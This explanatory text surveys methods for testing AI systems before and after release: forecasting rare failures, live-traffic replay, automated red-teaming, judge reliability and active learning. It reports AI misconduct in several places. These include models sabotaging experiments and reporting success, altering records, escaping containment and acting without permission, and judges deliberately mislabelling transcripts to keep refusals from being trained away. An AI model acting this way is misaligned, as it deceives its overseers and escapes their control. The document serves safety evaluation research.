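A language model can give different outputs to the same input, which gives another way to get more information from each test. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows the bad behaviour. Two requests may both look safe when the refund agent handles each of them once, even though the chance of the unauthorised payment is one in 10,000 for one and one in a billion for the other.

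Developers can sometimes calculate this number without running the model repeatedly. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a given output gives the probability of that exact output.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. With a test of 1,000 queries, the developers can measure Q(100) and roughly estimate Q(1,000), but they want Q(1,000,000). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n the score −log(−log Q(n)) often rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

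With such a line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so −log₁₀ Q(n) falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast values are then about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest query in 10,000 would trigger the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an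 average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

Most of these forecasts concerned one exact sentence. Counting any response with a telltale keyword instead required sampling 100 to 500 outputs per query. Those forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce such a response in more than half of attempts.

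The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, for example because fraudsters adapt to the refund agent. The straight line also depends on risk rising gradually from query to query. If one odd phrase triggers the payment almost every time and similar phrases never do, a test without the phrase contains no high scores to extrapolate from.

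Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure small elicitation probabilities with less compute, and Yang and colleagues developed such a method in 2026. They fine-tune a copy of the model until it often produces the unwanted output for a fixed input. They then sample from the copy and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

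The estimates were checked on events whose true probability could be calculated separately, mainly the appearance of a particular rare token in a text of up to 50 tokens. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used to train the copy.

These models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and a stray token is much easier to define than an unapproved payment. Longer outputs are also harder, because the weight is a product over all the tokens and can vary widely. The coverage problem from the contract example applies here too, since the copy may learn one easy route to the unwanted output and neglect the others. The usual diagnostic, which checks whether a few samples dominate the weights, can give a good result even when the samples miss an entire route.

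### Tests built from live traffic

Developers with a product already in use can build tests from its traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and generated the next reply with the model they were about to release. An automated grader counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they repeated the count on the new model's real conversations.

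Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts managed 54%. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It helped mainly where behaviour had changed a lot. (The researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the outcomes.)

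The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer the same requests from its live conversations again, but most of the gap remained. This came from differences between the test system and the live one, without which the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Realistic requests therefore do not ensure an accurate estimate if the software around the model differs.

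This is a particular problem for agents. If the refund agent's developers replayed last month's requests with the real payment tool, they would send out real money. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model, asked which of two sessions was real, picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model did not have these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

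*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for customer-service agents, in which every tool that could change something returns made-up responses. Batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and exposed faulty tool calls. A batch with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 3%, so such a screen is useful for catching common faults after an update. It also doesn't test the real systems behind the tools. With a simulated bank, testers could see that a refund agent had ordered a wrong payment, but not that the real bank's software sends some payments twice.

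Outside researchers rarely have access to live traffic. When Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Old conversations were still useful for ordinary chat, but they may not be for agents. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test than hand-written ones.

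Sample size is still a problem. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million (the chance of missing it is about 90%). They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. This is importance sampling again, and it can still miss a kind of failure that nobody suspected. Past traffic also contains few conversations that would test an ability that earlier models lacked.

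### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can hold back a model if its failures are common enough to appear in pre-release tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human involvement, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less easily on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

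According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which does not name the evaluations, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations. The press reports give no failure rates, but failures that make a model visibly worse than its predecessor on an ordinary evaluation are probably far more frequent than one in a million.

Testing had not prevented other incidents that summer. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI models that had escaped containment breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that another model accessed an Australian health database. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train without internet access got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours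 later. The model was still in training, so a test just before release would have come too late.

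## Automated search for inputs that make a model fail

Most pre-release tests consist of cases that someone chose beforehand, so the results of the first thousand have no effect on the next thousand. Automated adversarial search instead uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Uesato and colleagues searched for failures of their driving agent by ranking tracks that took only twelve numbers to describe. The refund agent reads free text, so a search needs something that can write plausible messages, and since 2022 that has usually been another language model. (Researchers often call this automated red-teaming, after the military practice of having a "red team" play the enemy.)

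### The search procedure

A generator proposes an input x, and the model under test, called the target, produces an output y. A judge then gives the pair a score s(x, y) for how harmful the output is. The score guides the next proposal, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

The judge is usually a language model or a smaller classifier, because people could not judge cases as fast as the search generates them. The score s is therefore a fast approximation to the catastrophe predicate c, and people check c only on the cases that score highly.

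Many searches maximise something of the form

E[s(x, y) + a · V(x) − b · U(x)],

averaged over the inputs that the generator proposes. V measures how much an input differs from those already found, U measures how unnatural it is, and the weights a and b set how much each matters. *DiveR-CT* (2024), for example, has separate terms for difference in meaning, difference in wording and gibberish.

Without the harm score, the generator would write varied, natural messages that are nearly all harmless, as in ordinary testing. Without V, the search tends to find one thing that works and repeat it. Without U, it can drift into text that no customer would send. One result in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) is a long, garbled prompt to which the target replied that the question made no sense.

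The right value of b depends on who might send the input. An honest customer will not type a garbled string by chance, but a fraudster will if it produces a payment. Developers who worry about attackers should therefore penalise strange inputs less than developers who worry about accidents.

### A language model that writes the tests

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) carried out the first large search of this kind at DeepMind. They targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the test inputs, and a much smaller version of it, trained to recognise offensive replies, judged the chatbot's replies.

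They began by simply sampling. The generator wrote half a million different questions for starting a conversation, and the judge flagged the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. The researchers then tried three ways of using these failures to find more:

- Putting some of the successful questions into the generator's prompt as examples raised the failure rate and kept the questions about as varied.
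- Fine-tuning the generator on the successful questions gave a similar failure rate but less variety.
- Reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward, gave the highest failure rates.

The researchers started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned generator and penalised it for moving too far from the starting version's next-word probabilities. This penalty partly served the purposes of both V and U, because the starting version wrote fluent and fairly varied questions. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, about eleven times the rate from sampling. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply, so the generator learned to ask this repeatedly.

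With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as a set written by paid human attackers. But 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from plain sampling. Automated search was therefore better suited to finding bad replies to inoffensive questions. Perez and colleagues also found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own contact details, and that one offensive reply in a conversation made further ones more likely.

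### An archive of different failures

Rainbow Teaming (2024) keeps its prompts varied by storing them in a grid, where each cell combines a kind of harm with a style of attack. The search picks a stored prompt, has a language model alter it to suit a particular cell, and tries the result on the target. The new prompt replaces the one in that cell only if the judge rates it more effective.

For the refund agent, the rows might be unauthorised payments and leaks of customer data, and the columns might be forged approvals and appeals to urgency. A forged approval that works every time would fill its own cell but could not replace a weaker attempt based on urgency. Developers would have a range of failures to train on, and the empty cells would show where the search had found none.

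People choose the rows and columns, however, so the grid has no cell for a failure that fits none of them. A search can also unintentionally concentrate on one approach. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), the successful prompts from the baseline search were mostly about historical scenarios. Telling the generator to write as a particular person, such as a political strategist, produced a wider range of successful prompts. Prompts written using expert-attacker personas alone succeeded 16% of the time, about 45% more often than the baseline. Personas of ordinary users produced more varied prompts than the baseline, but those prompts succeeded less often.

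### Agents that simulate a whole situation

The refund agent might reject a forged approval in a customer's first message but accept it in the sixth, after looking up the order and receiving a confusing answer from a database. A search over single messages would miss this failure.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that replaces the generator with an auditor agent. A person writes a short description of a scenario and what to look for. The auditor then plays the user, invents the tools and their results, and adapts to what the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the target deceived the user.

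For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor, and the same five each judged every transcript, giving 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per target. The targets' failures included deceiving users, undermining oversight and helping with misuse. Some targets also tried to report their fictional employer to outsiders when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean. They seem to have reacted partly to the scenario's narrative, which included messages about keeping the matter quiet.

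Petri mainly saved researchers time. One experiment that had taken Anthropic more than an afternoon to build by hand took about 15 minutes to recreate with it. People still had to provide the ideas, because the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though good at writing variations. The auditor models also made mistakes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target model in about 10% of transcripts.

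Petri is meant for finding new kinds of failure. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring a kind that someone already suspects. One agent works out what the behaviour would look like from a description of it, another proposes scenarios, and a third plays them out with the target model. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the tool reports the share that score at least 7. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction, using three sets of 100 scenarios for each model and behaviour (19,200 conversations in total). Designing and generating the four tests took a few days.

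The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next, at 0.75. Both figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

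Neither tool can estimate how often a failure will occur in deployment. Importance sampling would require knowing how much more common each scenario is in the test than in use, which nobody knows for scenarios an auditor agent has made up.

### Failures found in simulated workplaces

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious misbehaviour by recent models working as agents. They thought of workplaces where a failure would do harm, had the auditor simulate them, and read the transcripts themselves. When they found a striking case, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table gives three of the four case studies they published in July.

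| Simulated job | What happened in the main case | Runs with the counted failure, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent at an AI company, told to run an experiment it had objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made a key training step do nothing, then reported success | Covert sabotage: Gemini 3.1 Pro 11; Kimi K2.6 1; ten other models 0 |
| Assistant on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company | GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure the lawyer had not approved and disguised the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder | Altering records: DeepSeek V4 20; Grok 4.3 19; GPT-5.5 13; Claude Opus 4.8 1; Claude Sonnet 4.6 0 |
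| Assistant to a safety team whose company has published a misleading test result | Claude Opus 4.5 gave a nervous colleague evidence and helped her word a post to outside researchers | Leaking information itself: Claude Opus 4.7 3; six models 1 each; six models 0 |

The founder's laptop is the scenario closest to the refund agent's job. In the main case, GPT-5.5 sent the notices before it had read the lawyer's instruction to wait for her approval or seen the payment to the founder. After seeing both, it drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, and it disguised the record, but it later refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it helped at first, then contacted the lawyer and warned investors from the founder's laptop without his permission. A developer who ran the scenario only once could have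 seen any of these three outcomes.

The rates don't rank models fairly, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios while testing them on particular models, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the sabotage case. Another model's low score may mean only that nobody looked for the version that would make it fail. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the calculation used for clean tests, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still fail in about 14% of runs of the same scenario.

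The third row also leaves out cases where an agent coached a person to leak. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to recognise such coaching, because each message could look reasonable on its own, so they counted only leaks by the model itself. Claude Opus 4.5, which produced the main case, scored zero on that measure.

### Searching for categories of request

Finding a prompt that makes the refund agent fail is of limited use if a slight rewording prevents the failure, because customers will probably never send that exact prompt. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of request. A category is a short description in ordinary language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

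They used 1.4 million requests from public datasets to train one model to propose categories and another to write realistic requests within a category. To test a category, they had the second model write 16 requests, gave them to the target, and averaged the judge's scores for the replies. They used a separate judge for each of 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal behaviour.

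They compared two search methods. One uses reinforcement learning to make the category-writing model propose higher-scoring categories. The model that writes the requests does not change, so the requests stay realistic. The other method keeps a pool of the five requests that have drawn the worst replies so far. A language model describes what those five have in common, and the search then tries requests that share only some of those features, along with requests from random categories. Any that draw worse replies enter the pool.

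Each run used 102,400 requests, which is about two and a half hours of the refund agent's traffic. Both methods found worse categories than random sampling did in every setting tested. Reinforcement learning usually reached slightly higher scores in the end, while the pool method needed fewer requests to find a good category. The search can also exclude requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, and the failures that remain are the most surprising:

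- GPT-4.1-Mini, asked for a list of prison survival tools, often recommended improvised weapons and lockpicks.
- Claude Opus 4.1, asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, often suggested serious crimes such as staging accidents for insurance money.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, recalled its childhood in China.

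A request's subject, language and format can combine to cause a failure. Rahn and colleagues report that a small Llama model was far more likely to predict that AI would rule when the request was in Chinese and asked for a list. Removing features from a category lowered the failure rate, which helps developers find the cause.

Developers can also estimate harm in deployment from a category, but not from a single prompt. If the refund agent makes the unauthorised payment on 5% of requests in some category, and logs show that 200 requests a day belong to it, the developers should expect about ten such payments a day. Rahn and colleagues suggest using the categories to generate training data as well, and Anthropic has since built an agent, A3, that automates the repair of safety failures. Repetition is still a problem, because as reinforcement learning went on, the categories became more specific,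 sometimes with ten or more features, and the requests became more alike.

Investigator agents, developed at the research organisation Transluce, search for single prompts that make a model fail. A developer describes a behaviour, and a model trained for the purpose writes prompts likely to elicit it from the target model. Researchers have used reinforcement learning in this way to look for behaviour such as encouraging a user to self-harm. Rahn and colleagues object that failures found this way depend on exact wording, so they are unlikely to occur in ordinary use. That matters less when the threat is a fraudster, who can keep reusing a prompt that works.

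### When the judge is wrong

A search looks for high scores, so it finds replies that the judge scores wrongly as readily as real failures by the target. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, a target answered a question about a cat by saying politely that cats cannot be friends with people. The judge gave this reply a 0.99 probability of being toxic. A generator rewarded for that score will write more questions about cats. None of the human participants in the same work drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The paper treats this as evidence that automated search is strong, but part of the search's advantage may have come from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

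Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Say a search runs 100,000 conversations with the refund agent, and the agent makes the unauthorised payment in ten. A judge that catches nine of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 1,009 conversations. If investigators spend twenty minutes on each, they will need about 336 hours to find the nine real failures. The false alarms are tolerable because checking every conversation would take about a hundred times as long.

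Missed failures are worse than false alarms, because nobody looks at them and the search moves away from inputs like them. Perez and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. Judge models are also inconsistent. When Anthropic had a model score the same Petri transcripts twice for misaligned behaviour, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 also rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

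The fourth case study by Lynch and colleagues concerns judges that give the wrong label on purpose. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping to run a citizen surveillance system. The judge only had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the instructions, and the correct label was always non-compliant. In one version of the prompt, the judge read that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models not to behave that way. In another, it read that transcripts labelled compliant would be used this way.

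| Judge | Wrong labels when the correct label would train refusals away | Wrong labels when the incorrect label would do so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

In their written reasoning, the judges often acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect it. Without any statement about training, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time, usually arguing that a justified refusal counted as following instructions. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined to judge. When given an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges used it most of the time, but some false labels remained.

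Judges from other companies made far fewer such errors, with GPT-5.5 at 11.1%. This comparison favours them, because the researchers chose refusals of a kind that bear on Claude models' values. A judge is less likely to have moral objections to labelling refund payments. But the remedial loop uses these labels for retraining, the condition that produced the most errors, so people need to read some of the cases the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

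### Simulations that the target can recognise

A simulated failure matters only if the target model would behave the same way in real use, and it may not if it detects the simulation. Petri's first version contained many clues that its conversations were simulated. Auditor models playing human users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and some messages included dates that a recent model could identify as past.

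Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. The developers also revised the scenarios by hand. Together these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models produced statements that they were being tested. Unstated suspicion may not have fallen by as much.

Greater realism also made some results harder to interpret. The revised scenarios placed the opportunity to misbehave later and surrounded it with routine material, and some targets failed to notice it. Such a run gets the same score as one in which the target noticed the opportunity and declined it. Anthropic has since studied a more direct measure of realism, based on how easily one can tell an audit transcript from a real one.

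In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. This difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected how often it sabotaged the experiment.

### What an empty search shows

If a search of 100,000 conversations finds no unauthorised payment, the result directly shows only that this generator, with this budget and this judge, found none. The rule of three can't be used to put the failure rate below 0.003%, because it assumes independent cases drawn from live traffic. The search chose its own cases, and each depended on the results of earlier ones.

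A search may miss a failure because the generator is too weak. When Gupta and colleagues compared four models as the agent that plays out the scenarios, GPT-5 barely brought out one odd trait that they had deliberately given a target. With GPT-5, the target's average score was about one point higher than a normal model's, compared with about six points higher with the other agents. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was absent. Trying several generators reduces this risk, as does adding human attackers with software tools.

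The score helps a search find a failure only if inputs close to the failure score higher than other inputs, which isn't true of some failures. For example, if one odd phrase triggers the large payment and similar phrases have no effect, every proposed input without the phrase scores zero, and the search does no better than guessing.

Developers can test how sensitive a search is by planting a failure and checking whether the search finds it. Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten unusual traits, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. But these traits appeared readily in conversation, so this was a fairly easy test. Anthropic has released a harder one, AuditBench, which has 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours.

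## Active learning: choosing which cases to label and when to ask for help

Adversarial search creates test cases because developers do not yet have the ones that matter. Once the refund agent is in use, it receives a million real requests a day, but ten investigators who spend twenty minutes on each can check only 240 in an eight-hour day, or about one in 4,200. In active learning, the agent or a selection rule chooses which requests the investigators check.

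Developers can select cases from the logs after the agent has acted and use the labels to improve the next version. The agent can also hold a request and ask someone before it pays. Similar scores can guide which cases to label and when to ask, but only asking beforehand can stop an irreversible payment.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and cost

The most common selection rule picks the cases on which the model is least certain. If the model gives each possible answer y to a request x the probability p(y | x), its predictive entropy is

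H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x),

where the sum runs over the answers. With two possible answers, entropy reaches its maximum of one bit when the model gives each a probability of 50%, and it is zero when the model is certain.

High entropy can mean that the model has not learned enough, in which case a label will help. But it can also mean that the request is ambiguous, so that even a well-trained model could not tell from the message whether the refund is authorised. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced a rule that separates the two, called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It needs several models that all fit the training data. If θ stands for the weights of one such model and E for the average over all of them,

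BALD(x) = H[E p(y | x, θ)] − E H[p(y | x, θ)].

The first term is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the score is high when the combined prediction is uncertain but each model is confident. It equals the information that the label is expected to give about the right weights. Developers can get the models by training several copies, or by running one network several times with different parts switched off at random.

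Neither rule accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. A third option is to score each case by multiplying the estimated probability of failure by the cost of that failure. A 50% chance of wrongly paying $30 scores $15, while a 1% chance of wrongly paying $100,000 scores $1,000.

Suppose two models estimate the chance that a $100,000 payment is unauthorised, for three different requests:

| Request | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of the average | BALD | Expected cost |
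|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 | $50,000 |
| Disputed | 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | $50,000 |
| Confidently wrong (the payment is unauthorised) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | $0 |

BALD does not select the ambiguous request because its label would improve the models little. The agent should still hold that payment, since paying is as likely to be wrong as right. BALD is therefore better for choosing training data than for deciding whether to ask before acting.

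None of the three rules selects the request that causes the catastrophe, because the models are confidently wrong about it. Adding more models may not help, because models trained on the same cases can share a mistake, such as treating the word "approved" in the usual place as proof of approval. If both models estimated a probability of 0.1% instead of zero, the expected cost would be $100, which is more than for most small claims. But thousands of legitimate refunds to business customers could have the same score.

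BALD has two further weaknesses. First, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD measures how much a label reveals about the model's weights without considering which inputs the model will have to handle, so it may select odd cases that hardly ever occur. Second, retraining a large network after every label takes too long, so developers usually label a batch of high-scoring cases at once. The top 240 might be near copies of the same request, in which case labeling one would be almost as useful as labeling them all.

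### Does selection beat a random sample?

These formulas suit a model that answers "pay" or "refuse". A language model writes text by choosing each word from a vocabulary of thousands, and many of the choices are interchangeable. If it splits its probability evenly between "Your refund is approved" and "We have approved your refund", its entropy is high even though both sentences give the same decision.

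Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models*, trained a second model to score outputs for a required property, such as being inoffensive. They selected the inputs on which the main model's output scored worst. To reduce the risk of missing cases where the model was confidently wrong, they first grouped similar inputs into clusters and selected some from each.

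The researchers tested clustered selection on FLAN-T5, a small language model with 220 million parameters, which had to write polite replies to hateful posts. The model started with 100 random training examples and then received 100 more, chosen either at random or by clustered selection. GPT-4 wrote the reference replies, and two graduate students checked them. In a 2025 report for Brookings, an American think tank, the researchers give an accuracy of 75.8% with clustered selection and 65.0% with random selection. For posts about people of colour, who appeared rarely in the data, the error rate fell from 52% to 30%. That comparison probably includes few posts, because the test set was a random sample of only 400.

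The report's other case study, from *Coherence-Driven Multimodal Safety Dialogue with Active Learning for Embodied Agents* (2024), is a model that lets a household robot warn people about hazards, such as a knife at the edge of a table. A larger language model picked informative training examples from different clusters. With just 200 images of hazards, the safety score rose from a baseline of 79.95 to 82.03 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 78.65. People who tried the robot found it more persuasive than one running GPT-4o, but sometimes irritating.

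Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selection by uncertainty more directly in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, with less encouraging results. They used direct preference optimisation, in which a judge compares pairs of the model's own answers and training makes the preferred answer more likely. They compared choosing pairs at random with active selection, which took the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs that the model itself rated furthest apart. Active selection gave no consistent advantage on harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

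Active selection did make training more stable for one weak model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its scores on general ability tests fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge. With active selection, the scores hardly changed. The stronger models benefited much less. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also reports that selection methods perform more alike on larger models, and that different models need different data.

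Selecting for variety may work better than selecting for uncertainty. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) compared five methods, including random choice, for choosing 1,200 safety examples for an 8-billion-parameter model. One method chose examples that together activated as many different internal features of a model as possible, after adjusting for length. It gave the lowest rate of unsafe responses on five of six benchmarks.

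Selecting examples can also reduce the number needed for training. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as far larger sets did. A language-model judge selected 5,616 examples from the same pool of 40,000, and a keyword filter selected 21,566. But the comparison did not include 700 random examples, so some of the reduction may be because the full set contained many more examples than necessary.

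All these experiments measure average performance. A rule that reliably found the one request in a million that leads to the unauthorised payment would be valuable to the retailer, but it would hardly change that average.

### DAgger

When an agent works in many steps, its actions affect which situations it faces next. Suppose the refund agent learned to handle disputes in 100 steps from records of an expert's work. Those records contain only situations that an expert gets into. If the agent opens the wrong order at step 10, the records may not cover what it faces next, so it becomes more likely to make another mistake.

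Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how far such errors can build up. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert gets into. The learner's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

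T²ε.

A model has a chance of about ε of making a mistake at each of T steps, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, mistakes could spoil as many as 10 steps on average.

Their method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first version on the records.
2. Let the current version act, and record the situations it reaches.
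3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best version's excess cost is at most

uTε + a constant.

Here ε measures error in situations that the learner itself reaches. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same figures and a u of 2, the first term is only 0.2. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. In experiments on steering in a kart-racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., learners trained this way did better than those trained with earlier methods.

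The improvement from T² to T depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. After an unauthorised payment, for example, even the best expert cannot get the money back. One such mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, so u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to the order of T²ε.

Collecting the data is also dangerous, because the agent has to make the payment before the expert can label it as wrong. DAgger allows the expert to take some of the actions in early rounds, which prevents some mistakes, but the expert's share has to shrink towards zero. Developers can use DAgger safely with a simulated payment tool, or let the agent propose each payment and wait for approval.

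### When asking for help can prevent catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine whether an agent that asks first can become both safe and largely independent. In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t(x_t, y_t) be the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through every round is the product

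μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

Most online learning theory adds up the results of the rounds and bounds the average loss, which is enough for low-stakes decisions. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the chances in each round, so it can be low even when the average is almost perfect. An agent that is 99.9999% safe on each of a million decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

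The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes μ, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

In general, no agent can both ask for help rarely and guarantee low regret. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor would be certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

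The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent can only guess in the remaining sections, which make up at least 90% of the total, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

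Further assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is local generalisation, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, the difference in safety between the mentor's actions for x and x′, when both are applied to x, must satisfy

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. The impossibility result holds even with this assumption, so a second one is necessary: the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In one version of the theorem, the class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two answers. The sections in the impossibility proof violate this, because the mentor could choose either action in each of them and their number has no limit.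 This version also requires that the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places.

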